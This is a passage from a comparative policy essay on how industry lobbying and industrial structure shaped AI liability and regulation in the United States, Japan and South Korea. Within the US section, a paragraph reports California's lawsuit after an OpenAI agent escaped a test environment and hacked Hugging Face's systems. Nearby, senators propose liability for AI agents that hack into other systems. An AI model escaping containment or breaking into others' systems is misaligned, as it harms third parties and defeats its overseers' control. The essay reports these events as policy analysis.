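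NAM also wanted companies to assess their own compliance, with outside audits only in exceptional cases, and to be able to comply by following industry standards. Germany's VDMA asks for much the same. American and German manufacturers work within very different institutions, so this similarity suggests that the form claim depends more on the type of industry than on the type of economy.

Crain acknowledged that rules on uses put more of the burden on the company that uses an AI system, even though the system's performance depends partly on how the vendor trained it. Companies that use AI therefore have a "critical need for visibility" into its development. The EU addressed this problem in Article 25(4) of the AI Act, which obliges suppliers to help. NAM asked only that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop best practices with industry. NAM may have thought that an administration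 committed to deregulation would reject anything stronger. Its members also include makers of chips and computers, who might not welcome new duties on suppliers.

Carmakers focused on who should write the rules. In March 2025 their association and several technology groups asked for NHTSA to be the sole regulator of self-driving vehicles' hardware, software and operation, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In a filing to the Justice Department that September, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) gave an example of the trouble state rules can cause. California and New York both wanted to stop abusers from tracking their victims through connected cars, but California requires a signal inside the car when somebody outside accesses its location, while New York requires a notice when the tracking service is switched on. The association said it supported the aim and had drafted a federal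 bill to protect victims in every state.

The same filing included a request to halt state rules on the design of self-driving cars while the federal government writes its own. In separate comments on a proposed federal programme for such cars, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) accepted that states should keep handling traffic law and vehicle registration. Cain (2026), the association's policy chief, repeated the request for a federal framework in testimony to a House committee in January 2026.

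A federal standard for self-driving cars might also give carmakers a defence in court. After *Geier*, a company could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for omitting a sensor that the federal government had deliberately left optional. The association doesn't mention this advantage in its filing, and its complaint about conflicting state rules is reasonable either way.

Medical device makers made a similar case for the FDA. Their association, AdvaMed, wanted the agency to remain the only federal regulator of devices that contain AI. AdvaMed (2025) argued in a fact sheet that extra state rules would give patients no new protection and could put compliance with FDA requirements at risk. Kozyckyj, writing for AdvaMed, asked Maryland's legislature to exempt FDA-regulated devices from a state AI bill. Device makers also wanted the FDA to make fuller use of a procedure that lets it approve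 planned software updates in advance, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*. That would reduce the cost of review before sale without removing the review.

Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026), in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, propose the 1976 device law as a lesson for AI, warning that state laws risk recreating the inconsistent rules that device makers faced before it. One of the paper's authors works for the law firm Holland & Knight. A weakness in the argument is that federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects patients, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If federal law displaced state rules for all medical AI, the rest might go unchecked.

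AI developers wanted to displace state laws too. Just Security's review of the filings found that Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, complained about a patchwork of state rules. Google also argued that responsibility should lie with whoever controls each step of an AI system's development and use. In practice, that would leave a manufacturer responsible for much of what happens after it buys a model. Uber, which makes neither cars nor general-purpose models, also asked for preemption of state laws and for regulators to use existing laws first (PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*). Engineering companies are therefore not unusual in preferring existing laws. The American evidence for the form claim is stronger on technical standards.

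Preemption would affect the two groups differently. If Congress displaced a state's rules on driverless cars, NHTSA could still regulate them. No federal agency has the same authority over large language models, and the White House's March 2026 proposals for AI legislation opposed creating one, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Displacing state laws on model developers without replacing them would leave developers with very few binding rules besides general law and the risk of lawsuits.

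Developers had been friendlier to regulation a few years before. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023. Fifteen months later, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The institute also criticises a later California bill, SB 813, under which developers could have used a safety certification as a defence against lawsuits. Medical device makers have had a stronger form of this protection since 1976, although the FDA's full approval is a far more demanding test.

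### The push to displace state laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a provision to discourage states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The National Association of Manufacturers lobbied the Senate for it, according to the association's *Tech Manufacturers, NAM Call for Consistent, Light-Touch AI Rules*. The Meat Institute, an oil producers' association and a group of wholesalers signed a supporting letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), so the campaign reached well beyond engineering. The Senate rejected the provision 99 to 1.

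President Trump tried again that autumn, asking Congress to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed it (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). In December 2025 he issued an executive order against state AI laws, which the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) praised (*President Trump's AI Executive Order Will Boost Innovation and Manufacturing Growth*). An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold some funding, but it can't repeal a state law. NAM also welcomed the White House's 2026 proposals, saying they would avoid a "cumbersome 50-state patchwork" (National Association of Manufacturers).

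Later proposals combined preemption with federal duties on developers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

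In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The largest developers would have to publish their safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to the sponsors' press release on Capitol Releases. The release also says the sponsors narrowed the preemption. The licensed auditors would get broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, according to PolicyRisk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, called the bill better than the draft but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

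In September, Senate negotiators were considering a tougher bargain. Their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) added that federal courts would have a role. This resembles the 1976 arrangement for medical devices, which let Washington keep products off the market and stopped states from adding their own rules. If a final law also barred injured people from suing, developers would have the kind of protection from lawsuits that Medtronic used.

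Some members of Congress want to expand legal liability for AI. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable when the agents hack into other systems (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Later that month, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

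### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that software might count as a product when it fails to do its job. A chatbot's advice resembles the contents of a book, though a failure of its safety features is more like a defect in a machine.

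The best-known ruling on chatbots concerns Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker for its alleged part in building its technology into the app, a question Cardozo left open about the maker of the wheel. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

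The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products by statute and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that only uses a system would take on the developer's liability mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also limit developers' ability to escape liability through their contracts. It would be very useful to a machine builder that buys models on a supplier's standard terms. NAM, the carmakers and the device makers nevertheless focused on displacing state laws, which counts against the placement claim in the United States, as VDMA's position did in Germany.

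Car companies that write their own software have less to gain from such a law. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed a young woman and injured her companion. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, and one third on Tesla. Tesla owed about $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and it had no outside AI supplier to split the bill with.

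California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms the public in general, and that it misled people about safety. Neither claim depends on whether AI is a product. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

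State and local governments have used public nuisance claims before, against makers of lead paint and opioids. An attorney general can bring these claims without waiting for an injured customer, and is in effect asking a judge to write safety rules that the legislature hasn't written. The outcomes of these cases are hard to predict, which helps explain why a company might come to prefer a federal regulator.

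### Which states led?

California is suing OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco and is one of the state's most valuable companies. The states are a useful test of how industrial structure affects AI rules because they share a federal government, a currency and a broadly similar legal system. If having regulated engineering industries made a state want strict AI rules, Indiana and Michigan should have led the way.

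The table lists four states that went further than most. The manufacturing shares are for the mid-2020s and could be off by a percentage point or two. The national share is about 10 percent.

| | AI rules | Manufacturing, % of state GDP | Prominent industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Disclosure of training data; plans for catastrophic risks from the largest models | 11 | Software and AI, film, aerospace |
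| New York | Safety plans and incident reports for the largest models | 4 | Finance, media |
| Colorado | Duties on high-risk AI, such as hiring software | 6 | Business services, software, aerospace |
| Illinois | Limits on AI in hiring; a bill on the largest models passed in 2026 | 12 | Finance, machinery, food |

California, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, "has gone the farthest", according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Illinois passed its bill shortly before the Great American AI Act appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but then postponed its start from February to June 2026. A critical letter from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, notes that the state's Democratic governor signed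 the law with reservations and has called for a federal law to replace it.

Manufacturing averages about 8 percent of GDP in the four states. In Indiana it is about a quarter, and in Wisconsin, Kentucky, Iowa, Michigan and Ohio it is between 16 and 18 percent. None of those six had passed a comparable law for private companies by the end of 2025. This is evidence against the strictness claim, but not very strong, because four states chosen at random would have a 40 percent chance of including none of the ten most industrial states.

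Party control explains the pattern at least as well. Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in all four leading states, while Republicans controlled the legislature in most of the industrial ones. Virginia offers a cleaner comparison because its industries didn't change between the legislature's decision and the governor's. In 2025, the Democratic-controlled legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's law, and the Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it.

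Industrial states want to keep the power to regulate AI. Wisconsin's attorney general was one of 36 who opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. Local industry also seems to influence which uses of AI a state regulates. Tennessee, home of the country music business, passed a law in 2024 that protects singers from AI imitations of their voices.

California's laws on the largest models differ from what the state's AI developers would have written. The industry helped defeat SB 1047 in 2024, and the state passed a milder law the next year, which Anthropic endorsed. A state with a large AI industry has more experts, more reporting on AI and more lawmakers who know it well, so it may regulate earlier even though its companies resist. California can probably also be stricter because developers would find it hard to leave its engineers and investors.

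Self-driving cars provide the closest comparison between an AI state and an engineering state. In California, home of the driverless taxi company Waymo, companies need state permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public. Michigan, home of Ford and General Motors, passed a permissive law in 2016 that let carmakers run networks of driverless taxis. Early drafts reserved these networks for traditional car manufacturers, but lawmakers opened them to qualifying technology companies after Google objected. Consistent with Stigler's theory, Michigan's carmakers had found a use for regulation, but to keep out competitors rather than to make safety checks stricter.

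## Why has Japan, a manufacturing economy, chosen a light AI law?

Regulated engineering makes up a much larger part of the economy in Japan than in the United States, yet the AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 contains no fines and hardly any duties for companies. Self-driving cars and medical software are still checked before sale by ministries that had been approving products for decades before those products contained AI.

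### Poisoned milk and product marks

In 1955 the dairy company Morinaga made powdered milk with an additive that contained arsenic. The milk killed more than 100 babies and poisoned about 12,000. Drug companies kept selling thalidomide in Japan until September 1962, ten months after Grünenthal had withdrawn it in Germany. In 1968, toxic industrial chemicals leaked into rice oil at a factory in western Japan, and thousands of people who ate the oil fell ill.

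In *Consumer Politics in Postwar Japan*, Maclachlan (2002) writes that housewives' organisations built a consumer movement around cases like these. Parliament passed a basic consumer protection law in 1968, although big business, the ministries and the ruling conservatives had close ties. Maclachlan stresses the movement's work at the local level and with minority parties, and finds that the courts were of limited use to it.

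Japan regulated products by sector long before it passed an AI law. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1973 let the government set standards for potentially dangerous products such as motorcycle helmets, baby beds and soft-drink bottles, according to a timeline in TIME. Other laws already provided for certification marks on gas appliances, electrical goods and bottled-gas equipment. The economy ministry administers all of these laws, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2014). Each law covered one class of product, so a company that made both heaters and helmets dealt with the same ministry under different laws.

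The 1973 act also led to a voluntary safety mark with a compensation scheme. People injured by a marked product could claim from the scheme without suing, which helped keep disputes out of court.

Lawsuits did matter after the worst disasters. In the 1970s, patients who had developed a crippling nerve disease from a common stomach drug sued its makers and the government. TIME reports that a court accepted statistical evidence of the drug's effects and that a 1979 settlement gave 6,470 victims $540 million, or about $83,000 each. Judges in such cases demanded so much care from food and drug companies that the companies were liable almost regardless of fault. But ordinary accidents rarely reached a court, because Japan had few lawyers and claimants paid substantial fees in advance and had little power to obtain a company's files.

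According to the same timeline, the chemical company Showa Denko paid nearly $2 billion to Americans who blamed its food supplement for a rare blood disorder, but paid only a handful of people in Japan. Most of the supplement's customers were American, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between the legal systems, but a Japanese manufacturer could still see clearly that lawsuits cost more in the United States.

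### Twenty years of resistance to a liability law

Japanese law professors drafted a model law on strict product liability in 1975, a year before the European Commission made its own proposal. Business associations opposed the idea for almost two decades, warning of American-style litigation and arguing that ministry standards already protected consumers.

In August 1993, a coalition under Morihiro Hosokawa ended 38 years of conservative rule and promised to put ordinary people's lives ahead of producers' interests. Maclachlan's *The Seikatsusha and the Fight for Consumer Rights*, which draws on interviews from February 1994, found that consumer activists still doubted the government could overcome business opposition. But Parliament passed the Product Liability Act unanimously in June 1994, and it took effect a year later.

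Manufacturers got several protections in return. A claimant still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, without any legal presumption in their favour. The act includes the same development-risk defence as the 1985 European directive. It also protects a component maker that followed the buyer's design instructions and was not itself careless. This helps small suppliers, who can rarely refuse the designs of large customers such as Toyota.

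Japan's product liability law was a less drastic change for big exporters than for other firms, because they already faced strict liability in the United States and Europe. After companies accepted the law, industries set up their own centres to settle claims over cars, household appliances and other products, which gave companies a way to resolve most complaints before they reached a judge. Nottage and Wada (1998), in *Japan's New Product Liability ADR Centers*, found that these centres handled very few formal cases.

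That did not make Japan lax in every area. A reviewer of Nottage's *Product Safety and Liability Law in Japan* (2004) asked whether the country was still the "producer's paradise" of the 1950s, after a mass food poisoning with some 14,000 victims and recalls of hundreds of thousands of cars. Nottage thought it was not.

### Twenty-one deaths from water heaters

Until 2007 a manufacturer that learned of a fatal accident with its product usually had no duty to report it. In July 2006 the economy ministry revealed that carbon monoxide from Paloma gas water heaters had killed 21 people since 1985. In many of the heaters, repairers had bypassed a safety device that shut off the gas when the exhaust fan stopped.

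Parliament amended the Consumer Product Safety Act within months. Since May 2007, manufacturers and importers have had to report serious accidents to the government within ten days of learning of them, and the government publishes the reports. Reports of less serious accidents go to a technical institute, according to Nishimura & Asahi. The reporting duty doesn't depend on who was at fault, so a company can't wait for its engineers to finish investigating before reporting.

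The water heaters also exposed gaps in responsibility between ministries. In September 2009 the government opened the Consumer Affairs Agency, which now collects the reports. The agency's brochure *安心・安全 豊かに暮らせる社会に* (2026) lists the heaters among the reasons for rethinking consumer administration, alongside poisoned frozen dumplings from China, the illicit sale of contaminated rice and a lift accident.

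Approval rules for new machines can leave older ones unchanged for years. After a lift moved with its doors open and killed a teenager in Tokyo in 2006, the government required new lifts to have a device that protects against this fault. In fiscal 2024 only 39.5 percent of lifts had one, according to the Consumer Commission's *消費者基本計画の施策の取組状況等に関する意見* (2026), an opinion from the body that monitors consumer policy. Software has the opposite problem, because a company can change it overnight on every machine, including those approved years ago.

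### Why a downloaded model is not a product

The 1994 act applies to manufactured or processed "movables". Under Japan's Civil Code, a movable is a physical object, so the act doesn't cover electricity or software by itself. If a car's braking software fails, the car is defective and the carmaker is strictly liable, but the firm that wrote the software isn't.

Suppose a Japanese forklift using a vision model from an outside supplier fails to detect a rack in an Osaka warehouse and destroys ¥30 million of a customer's goods. The customer can claim from the forklift maker under the act. If the supplier delivered the model inside a camera unit, the unit is a movable and the supplier is strictly liable too. If the supplier delivered the same model as a download, the customer would have to prove that the supplier was negligent. So would the forklift maker if it tried to recover its loss from the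 supplier, unless their contract said otherwise. The act therefore leaves strict liability with manufacturers of physical goods, although the placement claim implies that they would want the opposite.

Japanese law is also stricter than European law in this example because it covers recall costs and damage to a company's property, as the law professor Tsuneo Matsumoto (2025) told the commission.

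Parliament has amended the act only once in three decades, to adjust the time limits for claims, according to a Cabinet Office summary (2025). Pressure for reform grew after the EU decided to treat software as a product. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the Consumer Commission heard from lawyers, an insurer's consultant and a manufacturer. In its August opinion, it complained that the act excludes software, that claimants struggle to reach foreign manufacturers and that the burden of proof is heavy. It feared a gap between Japanese and European protection and asked the Consumer Affairs Agency to review the act quickly.

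The agency has interviewed experts and studied foreign law, but there is no reform bill yet. The commission argues mainly on behalf of consumers, though it also mentions fair competition. Japanese manufacturers have the same financial reason as German ones to support the change, and they did not lead the campaign for it either.

### A law to promote AI

The government set up a study group on AI rules in 2024. One member represented Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and worked on quality at the electronics company NEC (Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025, minutes of the group's last meeting). In December 2024 the group concluded that binding rules should cover only matters where companies would not act voluntarily (Jiji Press, *AI事業者協力へ法整備*, 2024). In its report, it recommended combining guidelines with existing laws and leaving essential services to each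 industry's laws (AI Strategy Council and study group, *中間とりまとめ 概要*, a summary of the report).

Japan's parliament passed the AI law in May 2025. The Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, gives two reasons for it: Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and many people were worried about AI's risks. Only one of the law's 28 articles, Article 7, is effectively addressed to companies, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers in *日本の AI 法制* (2026). It says companies should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government policy, but they face no fine if they do neither.

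The government's powers are also mild. Under Article 16 it can collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. The prime minister leads a headquarters of all the ministers, which prepares a basic plan for AI. A draft of the first plan aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI (Cabinet Office, *人工知能基本計画骨子（案）*, 2025). In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a second plan, which commits the government to keep reviewing the law.

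Most of the detail in Japan's AI rules comes from guidelines. The government adopted one under the AI law in December 2025, and two ministries publish voluntary guidelines for businesses, most recently in March 2026. *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026), in the online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that officials plan to update the business guidelines by March 2027 to cover AI agents and robots. The update would include advice on giving these systems only the permissions they need and on stopping them when something goes wrong.

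In April 2026 the economy ministry, METI, added guidance on who pays when AI harms a third party. METI's summary, *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き 概要資料* (2026), notes that unclear liability makes companies hesitate to use AI. The guidance applies existing fault and product liability law to hypothetical cases, including one about AI that inspects goods, and creates no new liability.

When employees inspected items, a company might have been careless if one of them failed to look properly. With AI doing the inspection, METI's study group on civil liability for AI use asked whether the company had designed and run the whole system properly. Members stressed that this did not lower the standard of care, according to METI's *第３回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025). A company that follows METI's guidance could still lose in court, because judges are free to disagree with the ministry.

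### Cars and medical software need permission

Outside the AI law, Japan has binding rules for some of the same technology.

| Use of AI | Check before use | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | None | Nobody |
| Car that drives itself | Approval of the vehicle type, and a permit for driverless services | Transport ministry; prefectural safety commission |
| Software that finds tumours in scans | Approval or certification as a medical device | Health ministry or an authorised certification body |
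| Robot arm beside a worker | The employer's risk assessment, or compliance with an international standard | Nobody in advance; labour inspectors can act later |

Parliament changed the vehicle safety law in 2019 to cover automated driving systems. A carmaker needs the transport ministry's approval for the system, and later permission to change its software by remote update. Honda received the first approval in November 2020, for a car that could drive itself in motorway traffic jams. Since April 2023, a company must also get a permit from the prefecture's safety commission before running vehicles with no driver there.

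The approval depends on a test of what counts as an avoidable accident. A 2020 United Nations regulation, which Japan helped to write, compares the car with a careful human driver when another vehicle cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, at 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, such a driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead, the driver would hit it too, so a crash would not count against the car, but the car would have to stop for an obstacle that appeared 60 metres ahead.

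Japanese carmakers contributed heavily to this approach. Their association published a framework for testing automated cars against foreseeable traffic situations, and Japanese experts led the work on ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard based on similar ideas. The industry wrote much of the technical detail and the ministry kept the power to refuse approval, as the form claim predicts.

Japan has required software for diagnosing disease to be approved as a medical device since 2014, even when it is sold without hardware. Its medical law can therefore regulate a diagnostic program that its liability law doesn't count as a product. A 2020 reform lets companies get planned updates approved in advance, the kind of procedure American device makers want the FDA to use more.

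Companies that cheat on approval tests can face real penalties. In December 2023 Daihatsu, a carmaker owned by Toyota, admitted that it had cheated on safety tests for decades and stopped shipping all its models. The transport ministry revoked the approval of three of them. But the ministry had relied on Daihatsu's own test data for years without noticing the cheating, so the rules were not enforced as strictly as they were written.

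Japan's liability rules for self-driving cars are gentler on manufacturers. A 1955 law makes a vehicle's operator, usually its owner, pay for injuries unless they can meet a very demanding defence, and compulsory insurance covers the basic claim. In 2018 a transport ministry study group chose to keep this system for automated cars. The insurer pays the victim quickly and can then claim against the carmaker if the car was defective. The carmaker therefore faces an insurer with technical experts instead of an injured person in court, and insurers may find many small claims not worth pursuing.

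### What Japanese industry asked for

Keidanren has long preferred guidelines and existing laws to a single AI law covering all sectors, and Japan's own law contained little for it to object to. When the EU was drafting the AI Act in 2021, Keidanren objected that the definitions of AI and of high-risk uses were too broad.

Manufacturers do not seem to have fought over the Japanese law the way VDMA fought over the European one. When the study group invited comments on its report, 38 organisations replied. Only 8 percent of them, about three, were manufacturers, compared with 39 percent in information and communications (AI Strategy Council and its study group, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*, 2025). This figure is harder to interpret because JEITA, the electronics industry's association, also commented. But the draft put no duties on machines or cars, so carmakers and robot makers had little reason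 to comment.

Robot makers had already obtained one change to the safety rules. Japanese factories had to fence off any robot with a motor above 80 watts, which ruled out most robots that work beside people. In December 2013 the labour ministry allowed employers to remove the fence if a risk assessment showed that the robot was safe, or if the robot complied with the international standard. The new rule made it possible to sell collaborative robots in Japan, but it also made compliance depend on engineers' judgement instead of a fixed limit that any inspector could check.

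Japan's labour shortage gives government and industry a strong reason to spread AI and robots quickly. The working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about a fifth, or 15 million people, in 30 years, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026). The slides also cite an estimate that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save working time equal to 12 million jobs. A Japanese factory that can't fill its night shift is more likely to welcome those savings than to see them as a threat, as a union in Germany or the United States might.

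Japan also started behind in AI use. In a government survey for fiscal 2024, 27 percent of people had used generative AI, compared with 69 percent in the United States and 59 percent in Germany. Watanabe (2025), in *AIの現状と課題*, a talk that included personal views, blamed fear of malfunctions and a shortage of in-house IT staff, since Japanese firms tend to hire outside contractors to write their software. Clearer rules might help with some of these causes. For example, a factory manager who fears that a robot will malfunction might buy one sooner if somebody had certified it.

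Labour shortages and slow AI adoption don't follow from a large engineering sector, though. A country with Japan's birth rate but no car industry could want the same law. Trust in sectoral rules is more closely tied to industry, because Toyota and Fanuc already know the officials and standards committees they would deal with, and most software companies don't.

### Penalties for model developers

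On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would make the AI law stricter by adding penalties and requiring providers of advanced AI to prevent its use in cyberattacks (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). Fines would be up to ¥100 million, about $628,000, and individuals could go to prison for up to a year (Faisal, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, 2026). The maximum fine would be trivial for the largest developers and far below the EU's.

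A working group had set out the principles nine days earlier, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). Its outline covers AI powerful enough to play a central part in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government would punish them only for refusing to report or disobeying an order, not for carelessness itself. The group called a single law covering all AI risks inappropriate and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep handling most of them.

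The outline also addresses companies that build another firm's AI into their own services. The group thought it reasonable for the upstream provider to take the safety measures, and urged caution about imposing the same duties on a company that only embeds a model whose safety the law already covers. This roughly matches the placement claim's prediction for an economy with more engineering than software.

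But manufacturers probably didn't bring it about. The working group heard from six companies, all AI developers: NTT, OpenAI's Japanese arm, Sakana AI, Google, Anthropic's Japanese arm and SB Intuitions. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, while Google opposed duties before release. SB Intuitions, which belongs to the SoftBank group, wanted foreign providers to face the same rules, since otherwise only domestic ones would bear the cost. A duty to prevent cyberattacks also falls most naturally on the company that controls the model, whatever a country manufactures.

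Experience with the 2025 law was another reason for the change. The working group reported that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16. Firms have traditionally followed Japanese ministries' non-binding advice, partly because they would soon need approvals from the same officials. A carmaker that ignores the transport ministry's advice still needs the ministry to approve next year's model. An AI developer needs no approval in Japan, so it has much less reason to follow advice.

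Meanwhile, other parts of the government are loosening rules for companies that use AI. Ministers plan to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations that might hinder its use (Ziegler, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2026). The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council aims to propose changes for AI and self-driving vehicles around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). On 24 November, a separate panel of 12 experts began discussing who should pay when an AI agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking. It may report by June 2027 (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*, 2026). Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister, wants to avoid a "vacuum of responsibility".

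### Two readings of Japan

If only the AI law counts, Japan is strong evidence against the strictness claim. It has one of the largest engineering sectors of any rich country, no outside body dictated its choice, and it chose a law with no penalties. Even the proposed bill would leave most AI uses under voluntary guidelines. An employer can buy AI that ranks job applicants, which the EU treats as high-risk, and have no duty to test it for bias beyond what general employment and privacy law already requires.

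Japan's sector laws support a different reading. Japan requires permission to sell a self-driving car or a program that detects cancer, both of which can kill people. Its pre-sale rules for cars are stricter than those of the United States. If Japan's engineering industries shaped its approach to safety, their influence would appear in these laws rather than in an AI law written mainly with chatbots in mind.

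This second reading only partly supports the strictness claim. The United States, whose engineering sector is much smaller relative to its economy, also requires approval for the riskiest medical devices. Japan's approval rules for cars date from 1951, when the ministry controlled much of the industry and Toyota was a small company, so the strict rules came before the powerful carmakers. Japan's liability rules are weak under either reading, because the 1994 act does not cover software suppliers and injured people have to prove the defect with little access to a company's files.

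Japan's manufacturing economy better explains the form of its AI rules than how light they are. Both the 2025 study group and the 2026 working group chose existing sector laws over one law for all AI, and the rules for self-driving cars and factory robots rely on international standards that Japanese engineers helped to write. But much of the AI in Japan falls outside those sector laws. Relying on them can leave a chatbot or a hiring program with no specific rules, and a government that mainly wanted to avoid regulating would have made the same choice.

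## Do South Korea and China fit the pattern?

Japanese officials rejected a single law covering all AI risks, but South Korea, where manufacturing makes up more than a quarter of the economy, passed one in December 2024. China also depends more on manufacturing than Germany does, but it has no general AI law and regulates chatbots and cars separately. Regulated engineering is a smaller part of both economies than of Germany's. South Korea and China are therefore a good test of whether manufacturing in general leads to strict AI rules, but a weaker test of the influence of carmakers and machine builders.

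### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first horizontal AI law to apply in full, ahead of the EU's, which is still coming into force in stages. The Korean act has more provisions for promoting AI than for restricting it, and most of its duties concern "high-impact AI".

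South Korea's AI law treats a system as high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in an area the law lists. The list includes energy, drinking water, nuclear plants, health care, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans and school assessment, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The government can add other areas by decree. Factory robots are not on the list, so Korean robot makers had no reason to lobby as German machine builders did in Brussels.

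Companies decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it is, they need a plan for managing risks, a plan for explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, and a person who can supervise the system. They don't need a certificate from an outside body. Under Article 34, a company that has already taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having met these duties. Germany asked for a similar rule in the EU negotiations.

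Companies must also tell users when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and label AI-generated content. Developers of the largest models have separate safety duties.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Samsung Electronics takes in that much revenue roughly every three seconds. The ministry's power to order a company to stop an activity is a more serious threat, at least in theory.

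### The ministry and the activists

Park attributes the choice of a horizontal law, one that covers AI in every industry, mainly to the science ministry and civic groups. The ministry's AI division descends from the telecoms regulator, which had already extended its authority from phone networks to internet platforms. Such a law gave the ministry a strong position against other ministries that wanted to regulate AI. Civic groups such as People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted a law like the EU's, and the ministry needed their support and that of progressive lawmakers. Park says he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helped draft proposals to amend the act, so he is not a neutral judge of the ministry's motives.

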